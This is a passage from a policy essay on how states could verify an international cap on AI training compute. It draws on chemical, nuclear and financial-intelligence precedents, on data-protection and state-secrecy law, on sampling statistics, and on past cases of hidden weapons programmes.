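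A government has to collect details at home even to produce national totals. The British guidance on these declarations, *Aggregate National Data Electronic Declarations for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals*, calls for a separate form for each site. A state that offered only totals for AI training would avoid some embarrassment abroad, but it would still have to do nearly all the paperwork. The chemical thresholds also apply to each site separately. If a compute treaty copied them, it would miss a training run divided among four providers so that each share fell below the threshold.

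Nuclear material accounts are much more detailed. The analogy with AI is familiar, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has an appendix comparing compute with uranium. Under the model safeguards agreement that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 1972, a state divides its nuclear facilities into areas and accounts for all the material that enters or leaves each one. Operators keep records of individual batches. The state reports changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened. Operators also take inventory periodically and compare the results with their records.

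IAEA inspectors compare the state's reports with the operators' own records, count and weigh items, take samples, and use seals and cameras to watch material between visits. When material crosses a border, the sender and the receiver both report it, and the IAEA matches the two reports, as somebody would have to do with the two countries' entries in the example. The detailed accounts stay with the IAEA, and other governments mostly see its conclusions.

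Even batch records leave a margin of error. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, its accounts alone can't rule out the loss of 80 kilograms. Compute accounting has the same difficulty detecting small shares, and past use can't be measured again. An inspector can weigh the plutonium still in the store, but last month's chip-hours no longer exist, so she depends on logs and meter readings made at the time. The United States and China have also never been subject to the full safeguards system. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, they accept IAEA safeguards voluntarily, at facilities they have offered.

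New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, is the only one of the three under which rivals gave each other detailed data directly. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, according to a fact sheet by NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear risks. SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports that the two governments exchanged data twice a year and could carry out 18 inspections annually. They notified each other of changes between exchanges. Every missile and heavy bomber had its own identifier, so the other side could track it from one report to the next. A common customer code would similarly let states match the parts of a training run across different reports.

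The regular data did not show how many warheads each missile carried. Inspectors received those numbers when they arrived at a base, then chose a missile and checked it. Each government therefore withheld its most sensitive details until the other side had a right to see some of them.

New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. FAS's *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, an example of how vague such judgements become without data and inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year without verification, but Washington had not formally replied. China, which was never a party, said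 the next day that it would not join nuclear disarmament talks at this stage. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Opening the detail in stages

The best argument for exchanging only national totals is that governments might agree to it. A list of large customers could show a rival which companies work for the armed forces. The United States could also use the names of Chinese cloud customers to enforce its chip restrictions, and China would surely consider that before signing. Customer records would also produce false alarms, since trial runs can push a developer's total computing use above the limit. National totals reveal less, and inspectors can compare them with chip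 counts and electricity meter readings.

For the United States and China, national totals can't show whether anyone has broken a cap. A cheat needs only a few companies and a few cloud providers to hide a violation. Records linked to individual customers would expose this method and let inspectors choose customers at random for closer examination.

As a compromise, states could exchange totals routinely and open individual customer records after a defined trigger, such as a data centre using more electricity than its declared work would require, or a mismatch between two countries' figures for cross-border rentals. The inspector should also be able to open some records at random. If she could ask only when she had grounds for suspicion, the host state could infer something about what she knew from every request. The host would lodge hash commitments to its detailed records in advance.

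This simple form of the compromise would fail in the divided-run example, because nothing unusual would appear in the totals to set off a trigger. Somebody has to link the entries before there is any suspicion. The chemical treaty suggests making this possible by giving different information to different recipients. Rival governments would receive totals, an international secretariat would receive coded entries, and the names would stay in the host state until the secretariat had a reason to ask for them.

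The reports would also have to arrive quickly. Suppose the four rentals run from 1 March to 26 May and states follow the IAEA's timetable. March's figures, due by 30 April, would put the owner's total at 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. April's would bring it to 8.4 × 10^25, but might not arrive until 30 May, four days after the run finished. The developer would pass the limit on about 12 May, but the secretariat might not find out until 30 June.

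The chemical treaty has a better rule for this purpose. States declare the coming year's planned activity and must report any addition at least five days before it starts. Cloud companies could also report in advance because, as Seferis and Fist note, customers must specify the number of machines and the rental period when they reserve a large cluster. If the providers reported the four reservations under the same code by 24 February, the secretariat could calculate, before any of the chips started work, that 40,000 chips running for 87 days might reach a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

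The secretariat would then ask the two host states whether this was one run or several. If the developer said it was training four separate models, the secretariat could request an entry for each run and monitor the traffic between the clusters. It would ask for names and full files, under managed access, only if the answers didn't match the measurements, so most customers would never have theirs requested.

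This arrangement would catch a developer that was deceiving its own government. It would be much less effective if the government were helping the developer, because the national registry could give the four companies four different codes.

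## Which laws and secrets stand in the way of showing records to foreigners?

If an international secretariat asked a provider today to identify the customers behind four coded entries, the provider might break its home country's laws by answering. Governments that wanted a training limit could change most of these laws. They would find it much harder to stop a rival from using the records to learn things unrelated to compliance.

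### Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people, so it covers the names and e-mail addresses of a company's directors and owners but not the number of chips the company rents. Under Article 48, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data has legal force in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, and a request alone never gives a provider legal grounds to answer. The European Data Protection Board, in *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), applies Article 48 to requests for any purpose, including those from national security agencies and financial regulators.

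A treaty could supply those grounds if it required providers to answer and protected people's data about as well as EU law does. The second condition is harder to meet. The EU's highest court struck down data-transfer arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance, and a treaty that sent names to Beijing would presumably face the same challenge. The GDPR also has exceptions, such as for important public interests, but the board reads them as mainly covering occasional transfers, which would rule out monthly reports. The parties could avoid some of these problems by keeping names in the host state and exporting only codes, though a code that stands for one identifiable owner may still count as personal data.

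Under Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, a foreign order for non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU also needs an international agreement. Without one, a provider that would risk breaking European law by complying may do so only if the order is specific and reasoned and a foreign court can review the provider's objections. If the provider thinks the data may affect national security or defence, it must consult a national authority, and it may refuse the order if it gets no reply within a month. It must also tell the customer before complying, unless the request serves law enforcement. An inspector asking about an 87-day training run could therefore wait for about a third of the run, and the developer would know about the request.

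The article seems aimed at the customer's own data, so it may not cover the provider's billing records. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *International governmental access to data* that the act does not prohibit transfers abroad as such. A treaty that named the records and required requests to go through a national authority would remove most of the doubt.

### China

Article 36 of the National People's Congress's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. In serious cases, a company that does so can be fined up to 5 million yuan and may lose its business licence. Earlier drafts covered only replies to foreign requests. The final text dropped that condition, so companies can't volunteer data either, according to the Chinese law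 firm Global Law Office (2021).

It is unclear whether a treaty secretariat would count as a law enforcement body. In *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021), the US law firm Jones Day raised a similar doubt about data that a foreign court orders a company to give to a private party. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers could start exchanging customer identifiers before an international body exists. The same uncertainty might arise there if the foreign provider had to pass the identifiers on to its government.

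A treaty could settle all this fairly easily. Article 36 already requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under international agreements or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. It bars Chinese companies from cooperating against Beijing's wishes, but Beijing could not use it as a legal excuse for breaking a treaty it has signed.

China's secrecy law is a bigger obstacle because it leaves much to officials' judgement. The National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) covers secrets about the economy, science and technology as well as defence. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, decides what counts as a military secret, so it would probably have a say in any treaty that covered military customers.

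The 2024 revision also requires government bodies and other organisations to manage data more strictly if they become secret only when combined, according to the Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024). This complicates the idea that countries should show national totals first because totals reveal least. The sum of all chip rentals could be a state secret because it shows the country's computing capacity, even if one company's rental of 2,000 chips is an ordinary business record.

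Under the previous version of the law, an organisation that wanted to give secrets to foreigners needed approval from a central ministry or a provincial government, and a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. The new version refers only to "relevant state provisions", according to NPC Observer's comparison. Beijing could therefore write special rules for treaty inspectors without amending the law. It could also classify a record after an inspector asked for it, unless the treaty listed the information that no party may withhold as secret.

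### The United States

The Stored Communications Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018), bars companies that offer computing services to the public from knowingly giving customer records to a "governmental entity", with exceptions such as customer consent and emergencies. This may be why the sponsors of the Cloud Security Act want to give providers clear permission to report suspicious customers to the Commerce Department. But the Stored Communications Act defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local agency in the United States. Read literally, it lets an American provider volunteer billing records to a foreign ministry when it could not volunteer them to its own government. Congress made this reading less certain in 2018 by adding an exception for foreign governments that have a special agreement with Washington, an exception they would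 not need if the literal reading were right.

Those agreements come from the CLOUD Act, which the U.S. Department of Justice explains in *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019). The act requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce records they control, wherever the records are stored. The US government could use this power to collect records from American-run data centres in Malaysia, but the provider might break local law by complying.

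The agreements would be little use to a treaty inspector because they don't cover most of the rentals the inspector would need to see. A foreign government can use an agreement only to investigate serious crime, and must name specific people or accounts. The government can't collect data in bulk or target Americans or anyone in the United States, and the agreement doesn't oblige the provider to comply. To get an agreement, China would also have to meet the act's standards on privacy and the rule of law. Congress would need to pass a separate law for a training limit, as it did for chemical weapons.

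No statute or treaty can override the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, including searches of businesses. It limits inspections more than reporting requirements. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the duty of banks to report large cash transactions, so a duty to report large compute rentals would probably survive. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), however, the court struck down a rule that let police demand to see a hotel's guest register on the spot, and a cloud company's customer list is much like a guest register. The court held that the hotel must have a chance to get a neutral review before facing a penalty for refusing.

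The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention shows how to work within these limits. Officials first ask the site's owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, they can get an administrative warrant, which doesn't require evidence that the company has done something wrong. For a challenge inspection, which another state requests because it suspects a violation, they need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. That could be a serious problem for a limit on AI training, because the accusing state's suspicion might rest on intelligence that it would never show an American judge. The United States might then have to break the treaty because its constitution wouldn't allow the search without a warrant.

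Trade secret law is more likely to require the government to compensate companies for showing their records to foreigners than to prevent it from doing so. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court treated a company's confidential data as property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses such data after promising not to. The government can require companies to hand over the data, and Congress could set up a compensation scheme in the law implementing the treaty. Contracts between providers and customers usually allow disclosures that the law requires, so most of them would not prevent disclosure if the same law required it. Contracts for classified work would need a separate rule, as would customers who could sue in a country outside the treaty.

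### What a rival could learn

In the invented log entry for the example run, customer C-209 rents 20,000 H100s from 1 March to 26 May. A rival who read it in March could guess that a large new model was due in the summer. Shorter rentals in the previous months would suggest when the developer ran experiments and how often it had to start again. Daley warns in War on the Rocks that even a series of aggregate reports might reveal this pattern.

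Records of idle chips are also sensitive, because they show how much computing power a country has to spare. If 30,000 H100s stand unrented for months, a rival can work out that the country could complete a run of about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days without displacing any customers. Patterns of outages would show how reliable the country's data centres are. Customer names could reveal which sites work for the armed forces or intelligence agencies, and those sites might become targets in a war. Daley also expects future AI systems to find things in old records that nobody can find today, so a government can't know how much it reveals by handing them over.

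Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem explains why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to be confident that its rival isn't cheating, but the rival must be able to grant it without exposing weaknesses that could lead to defeat in a later war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, there is no deal, even when both would prefer one to an arms race. Iraq had reason to worry about such exposure in the 1990s, when American intelligence used UN weapons inspections as cover for eavesdropping on Iraqi security services.

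The conflict is worst when outsiders can't see enough on their own and forbidden work happens alongside permitted work. In Daley's account of Vaynman's work with Tristan Volpe, missile silos are the easy case because satellites can count them and they have no civilian use. Biotechnology is the hard case because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Data centres are easy to see from outside, but it is hard to tell from the equipment inside whether the work is permitted.

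Daley's answer is a design requirement he calls "filterability". The evidence of compliance must be separable from everything else, and the inspected state must be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He considers this unproven for advanced AI chips against a determined state. The table applies the first part of the requirement to customer records.

| Information | Why the inspector needs it | What else it reveals | Can the parties separate the two? |
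|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's name | To link rentals by the same developer | Military and intelligence customers | Mostly, with a common code, except for very large customers |
| Chips and hours | To calculate the most computation possible | A laboratory's budget and the country's spare capacity | Partly, by releasing only whether a total exceeds the limit |
| Dates | To add up stages of a run and compare them with power readings | When a new model is likely | Partly, by delaying reports, which also delays detection |
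| Location | To check the records against chips and meters | The most important sites in a crisis | Hardly, if she is to visit |
| Power and traffic logs | To tell training from other work | How a developer organises its training | Only if the analysis stays inside a secure facility |

Customer records do better on this test than a visit to a data centre, because the host can remove or encode individual fields before anyone sees them, whereas it can't take back what an inspector has seen in a server hall. But the more fields the host removes, the less the inspector can check against physical evidence. The second part of the test is harder to pass, because the host knows which records it handed over but can't confirm that the other side deleted its copies. It could instead let inspectors read the records in a supervised room and leave with only their notes, but this would make large-scale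 analysis much slower.

### Managed access and confidentiality rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention has rules meant to protect secrets during and after an inspection. During a challenge inspection, the host country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical tests to whether the treaty's listed chemicals are present, and it may let inspectors enter only a certain number of rooms, which they choose at random. If it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is going on there.

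A compute treaty could copy these rules almost directly. The provider could black out names and prices and let the inspector choose which entries to open. A sample would give her less assurance than the full set of entries. If she opens 50 of 1,000 entries at random, she has a 95 per cent chance of missing a false entry if there is only one, but only about a half per cent chance of missing every false entry if there are 100.

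In 2015 the IAEA let Iranian staff take samples at Iran's Parchin military site under an agreed procedure while the agency monitored them remotely. The agency considered the samples authentic, but critics thought that a suspect should not collect the evidence. A cloud provider that exported its own records while an inspector watched by video would face the same criticism.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex governs the information inspectors take away from a plant. Staff may see it only if their work requires it, and their secrecy agreements last for five years after they leave the job. Where possible, the secretariat stores data in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant. If information leaks, the director-general can discipline staff and waive their immunity from prosecution, but the organisation is not liable.

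Companies have admitted inspectors thousands of times under the convention, which suggests that routine inspections can coexist with trade secrets. Challenge inspections are more intrusive, and no state is known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, even though several have accused others of violations. Managed access under the challenge inspection rules has therefore been tested only in exercises.

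Confidentiality rules also do little to stop outsiders from stealing records. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from a car park in The Hague. A secretariat with records of every large AI customer in the United States and China would be a far more attractive target. Baker and colleagues list the concentration of information and power among the harms that careless verification could cause. Leaving names and full files in the host state would reduce the damage from a break-in, but the secretariat would then depend on the host to produce them.

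### Leaving out the military

The IAEA's Additional Protocol gives the agency's inspectors wider access in countries that have agreed to it. A state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a weapon, as long as the agency can still do what it needs to rule out undeclared nuclear work. The United States accepted the protocol in 2009 with a much broader exception, which lets it exclude any activity of "direct national security significance", along with related places and information. It decides for itself what qualifies.

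This does little harm to the IAEA's work, because the United States is allowed nuclear weapons and nobody relies on the agency to show that it has none. But a training limit would apply to the United States, and its government might be among those most tempted to exceed it.

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 50,000 H100s and exempts 5,000 of them as military. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the exempt chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, enough to break a limit of 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them about 19 months. The exemption would also reveal to a rival how many chips the armed forces use at that site, which the state may have wanted to hide.

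The parties could cap the number of exempt chips and let inspectors confirm that these chips have no fast connection to the others. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a few thousand exempt chips per country might be tolerable for a year or so at a time. An unlimited exemption like the American one would make the rest of the accounts nearly useless.

### Releasing only the answer

An inspector mainly needs to know whether any owner's total computing use exceeds the training limit. Someone could calculate this from the full records and give her only the result. The trusted clusters proposed for re-running training could do the calculation, although an ordinary computer that both sides can guard would be enough to add up a few thousand billing entries.

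Cryptography might make the shared computer unnecessary. In secure multi-party computation, each side enters its figures in scrambled form and both learn only the agreed result. Employers in Boston have used it to calculate pay gaps between men and women without showing one another their payrolls. The United States and China could use it to add up one owner's rentals in both countries, provided they had a common code for that owner.

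Chemical weapons inspectors already use a simpler version of this idea. Their analysis equipment can run in a "blinded" mode that reports only substances in an approved database, so they don't learn what else a plant makes. But they can miss anything the database leaves out. The convention's list of controlled chemicals didn't include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after one of them was used to poison a former Russian spy in Britain. Software that checked only for single owners above the limit would similarly miss a developer that had divided its training run among four companies with different codes. A person reading the files might notice that all four had the same telephone number.

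From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar approach for nuclear warheads, using devices that would measure the radiation from a closed container and show only a green or red light. They built prototypes but never put the system into use. The host had to be sure that the device leaked nothing, and the inspector that nobody had rigged it to show green. A program that adds up billing records should be easier to check, since both sides can read its code and run it on invented data first.

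The parties would have to fix the questions in advance, because even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret. If an inspector could choose a new threshold each time, ten questions could narrow an owner's total to about a thousandth of the possible range. The inspector would also need assurance that the entries were complete, because hash commitments could show only that the host had used the entries it had submitted earlier.

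## What if the host government falsifies or withholds the records?

A customer who lies to a cloud company has to get past the company's meters, its auditor, the regulator and possibly a court. If the host government is behind the lie, it may have authority over all of these checks. It can pick the auditor, control the register of who owns each company, prosecute an employee who tells the inspector what happened, and order the provider to change its logs. Scher and Thiergart judge verification methods against this kind of opponent, a state with plenty of money and skill.

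Signatures and hash commitments don't help much here, because the government can decide what the provider writes before anyone signs it. But the government needs many people to give the same false account, and it can't edit files in other countries.

### False, missing, misattributed or late

In the hypothetical log entry, customer C-209 rents 20,000 H100s for 87 days. A false entry would still show the rental but get some detail wrong, such as the number of chips or whether they were idle, and an inspector could check it against a meter reading or a chip count. If the entry is missing, she has nothing to check, though compute accounting may reveal the gap if the chips are in a building she knows about.

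A record with a false customer identity gives the correct chip-hours but hides the real user. Someone cheating without government help needs forged papers or a front company that can pass a background check. A government can issue genuine papers and give the front company a registration number, directors and a tax history, so checking the customer against the national register shows only that two government records match.

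The host can also refuse to hand over a record, or promise it and not deliver. Delay is easy to excuse, since a ministry may have to review the file or a court may have to hear the company's objections. If the training run takes 87 days, a violator may need to delay for only three months to finish it.

### What 300 checks can find

Suppose 1 per cent of the entries on a long list are false, and the inspector can check each one independently. Every random check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a true entry, so the probability that 300 checks find at least one false entry is

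1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

The chance of finding a false entry depends much more on the share of entries that are false than on the length of the list. If 0.1 per cent are false, 300 checks have only a 26 per cent chance of finding one.

Checking log entries independently is hard. If an inspector compares an entry with the provider's own invoice, she learns only whether the two records agree, and the host could have falsified both. If her test detects only half of the false entries she samples, she needs 600 checks instead of 300 to have the same chance of finding one.

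Entries also differ in size. One huge training run could be a single entry among 100,000 small rentals, and a random sample of 300 entries would almost certainly miss it. The inspector should therefore draw chip-hours at random and check the entries they belong to, so that larger rentals are more likely to be checked.

None of this helps detect omissions. If a host lists 10,000 genuine rentals and leaves out 100, the inspector can check every entry on the list without finding any of the missing 100. She has to start from another list, such as the serial numbers in the hall or the chipmaker's deliveries, and look for what is missing from the host's list.

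### Iraq: accurate accounts next to a secret programme

Iraq hid its nuclear weapons programme from inspectors by leaving it out of its declarations. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and the IAEA inspected its declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. The declared areas took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) recounts that Iraq ran the secret programme for a decade, much of it in other buildings at the same centre, without the inspectors detecting it. Inspectors at the time mainly checked what a state had declared.

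After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq in April 1991 to declare everything it could use to make a nuclear weapon. On 18 April, Iraq denied having any weapons-usable nuclear material. In May, inspectors visited Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, and noticed that the site had needed far more electricity than making transformers would require.

Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the inspectors had left. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium. In June, guards kept inspectors out of the military camp where the equipment had gone. When the inspectors got in three days later, the equipment had disappeared. They then went to another camp without warning. While guards argued with the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Their colleagues drove after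 it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment.

On 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Some of the uranium had come from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, so sellers abroad presumably had a record of it. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons programmes, left the country, and Iraq hurried to disclose what it expected him to reveal.

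The IAEA had almost finished destroying or removing the forbidden equipment and materials by early 1994. The discovery of the secret programme also led the agency, in 1997, to adopt the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

### North Korea: two gloves that didn't match

North Korea gave the IAEA its first nuclear declaration on 4 May 1992. It said it had separated plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and by July the results contradicted that account, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

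Hans Blix, who led the IAEA, told the Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were like "two gloves which don't match", so there had to be more of each somewhere (IAEA, 1993). The samples couldn't show whether the missing plutonium came to grams or kilograms.

The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures that North Korea had not listed, according to a history on a UN website. Inspectors had visited one of them in September 1992 and seen an ordinary one-storey building. Images taken during construction showed a lower floor that landscaping later hid. North Korea said both sites were military and refused to let inspectors take samples. It announced on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach.

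About nine months passed between the first contradictions and that finding, long enough to complete the 87-day example run three times. Inspections then largely broke down, though there were later periods of monitoring. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. In 2022, the agency reported that it had had no access to any site in the country since April 2009, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

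An AI inspector would have less physical evidence to sample than a nuclear inspector. Blix said that each kilogram of separated plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is hard to hide and which chemists can analyse years later. AI training leaves nothing comparable. The trained model remains, but it is easier to hide because it fits on a few disks.

### Syria: thirteen years of corrections

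Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation destroyed. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) kept finding gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and by October 2024 Syria had amended it 20 times, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. In June 2025, 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised were still open (Global Issues, *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile*, 2025).

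The inspectors could show that the declaration was incomplete, but not where the missing weapons were. That changed after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government let inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria had originally declared 26 locations, and the OPCW suspected about 100 more, according to AP (2026). At a meeting reported in UN News' *Syria*, Syria's UN representative said the new government had also handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents by June. Russia's delegate at the same meeting questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and said the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself".

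In its May report, the OPCW (2026) still could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete. Syria corrected it in June, adding a production facility and two storage facilities, and in August destroyed 42 aerial bombs, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Member states had suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation in April 2021, but that was after investigators had confirmed chemical attacks, as TRT World's *Syria grants full access to chemical weapons sites* explains. Syria regained those rights in July 2026. The incomplete declaration by itself had led to little more than years of critical reports.

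These cases are discouraging for a treaty between the United States and China. Inspectors established the facts in Iraq because it had lost a war, and in Syria because its government had fallen. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic. He found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty, whereas weaker systems had repeatedly missed secret facilities. But he counts at most a few known attempts to cheat the strong systems, and his count excludes any violations that nobody detected.

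### Evidence the host doesn't control

Because so few companies make AI chips, Scher and Thiergart would track the chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. If a chipmaker's records show that it delivered 60,000 H100s to a country that declares 50,000, inspectors can ask about the other 10,000 without having found the building that holds them. Customs records could expose the same gap. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) cite as a precedent the US programme Blue Lantern, in which the State Department checks arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. But a country can avoid customs records by making its own chips, and its government can then order the chipmaker to falsify or withhold the sales records.

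Electricity exposed a false claim at Tarmiya, and it could also expose a data centre declared as a warehouse if the site used as much power as a small town. Wasil and colleagues think such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations, and a state could hide a data centre's consumption by building the data centre inside a power plant. The host probably also controls the grid company, so an inspector would need her own meters or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, grid data obtained by spying.

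Other companies' financial records are useful mainly when those companies are abroad. C-209's rental would cost about $84 million at $2 an hour per H100, a price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates. If C-209 is a front company with no visible business, the inspector will want to know who paid, and a foreign bank or equipment supplier may have records that the host can't alter. If the customer, the provider and the bank are all in the host state, though, the government can make their records agree. Baker and colleagues similarly treat financial audits as a supplement because documents can be forged, though forgery is riskier when an employee might talk.

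Many employees work on a large AI model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A hidden data centre would also involve builders, guards, suppliers and the people who paid the bills. Baker and colleagues want relevant staff to make regular visits to a building that the inspecting party has secured, all of the same length so that nobody stands out. During a visit, an employee could read the declaration about her own work and say whether it was true.

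Rewards can encourage whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues cite three who exposed the bank Merrill Lynch and received $83 million after it paid a $415 million settlement. But the law protected those whistleblowers, while someone who exposes a secret government training run may go to prison, where money is of little use. Baker and colleagues mention asylum as an incentive, but admit that a small, loyal and closely watched team might keep the secret anyway. AI may also make such teams smaller by taking over more of the engineering.

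Staff may accidentally reveal a violation in interviews, because hiding it requires several people to tell the same false story. Agreed limits on the questions would protect trade secrets. Inspectors have to be able to choose whom they interview. Until August 1995, Iraq tended to offer the IAEA only a spokesperson for each technical subject, and inspectors learned much more once they could talk to everyone relevant.

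National intelligence has been the best way to find what a state left out. The IAEA has often learned of violations from governments' spies and satellites. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues builds on this by having the United States and China each run their own verification, with access to everything the treaty body collects. It also borrows a rule from the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring.

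Intelligence can also be badly wrong. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for nearly four years. Baute, who led the IAEA's Iraq office, writes that in their absence people took the most pessimistic readings of vague intelligence at face value. On 7 March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the agency told the Security Council it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded later that month, and the search that followed found no revived programme either. A tip about a secret training run is therefore better used as a reason to send inspectors than as a substitute for inspection.

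### When the host says no

The IAEA's board found North Korea in breach for denying access, and separately found that the agency could not verify that all the nuclear material was still in peaceful use. The board did not have to prove that North Korea was building a bomb to make either finding. A compute treaty could similarly make it a violation to miss a fixed deadline for producing a record, whatever the record contained. Otherwise a state with something to hide would always refuse, since refusing would hurt it less than being found out.

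An honest host government may also refuse to provide records, because the chips may be working on a weapons design or breaking codes, neither of which a training limit forbids. Suppose, using invented figures, that inspectors make 1,000 requests and 50 of them concern real violations. If violators refuse 90% of the time and honest hosts refuse 10% of the time, 45 refusals will come from violators and 95 from honest hosts. A refusal therefore makes a violation much more likely, but about two-thirds of refusals still come from honest hosts.

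Managed access changes those numbers. If honest hosts can protect their secrets by covering names or supervising the reading room, and only one in a hundred still refuses, there are about 10 innocent refusals and 45 guilty ones. It is then reasonable to presume that a host that refuses is guilty. Blix took roughly this position in 1993, when he said that calling a site military did not exempt it from inspection but offered to discuss ways to protect legitimate secrets. On these assumptions, a treaty that punishes refusal without offering such protections will mostly punish the innocent.

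Baker and colleagues suggest escalating in steps when the evidence is ambiguous. The inspecting party would ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, and then ask for more intrusive access than the treaty normally allows. In extreme cases, it could demand that the host switch off the chips until the matter is settled. Switching off 20,000 H100s would cost nearly $1 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, so nobody should be able to demand it lightly. But a shutdown removes the benefit of stalling, because the suspected run can't continue while the two sides argue. It works only for chips that the inspector knows about and can confirm are off.

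Enforcement is weaker still. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. If either of them refused to open its records, the other's most realistic response would be to stop observing the limit. The refusing state could also leave the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and the IAEA insisted in 1993 that inspections continue during that time, but North Korea would not admit the inspectors. Three months is too short for a treaty on AI training, because a state could give notice on the day it started the 87-day example run and finish before its obligations ended.

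## Could states exchange compute records as they exchange financial intelligence?

Governments, including some rivals, regularly send one another information about bank customers. They have rules on who may request it, when the other government may refuse and how the recipient may use the information. A limit on AI training would need similar rules for compute records. Know-your-customer checks for compute already come from banking, and the method of sending the results abroad might too.

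### How a bank's report reaches a foreign government

Suppose a Canadian bank notices that a small furniture importer keeps receiving large payments from a company in Japan. The bank sends a suspicious transaction report to Canada's financial intelligence unit, a national centre that collects and analyses such reports. The unit compares the report with those from other banks and with police records. If it still suspects money laundering, it can ask Japan's unit who owns the company. The Japanese unit gets the answer from Japanese banks and registers and sends it to Canada, so Canadian officials never deal with a Japanese bank.

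Two international bodies set the rules for exchanging financial intelligence. One is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that publishes 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Under *Recommendation 40*, which FATF's Caribbean partner body (CFATF) reproduces, countries should share information both on request and unprompted, and should not refuse a request merely because banks owe their customers secrecy.

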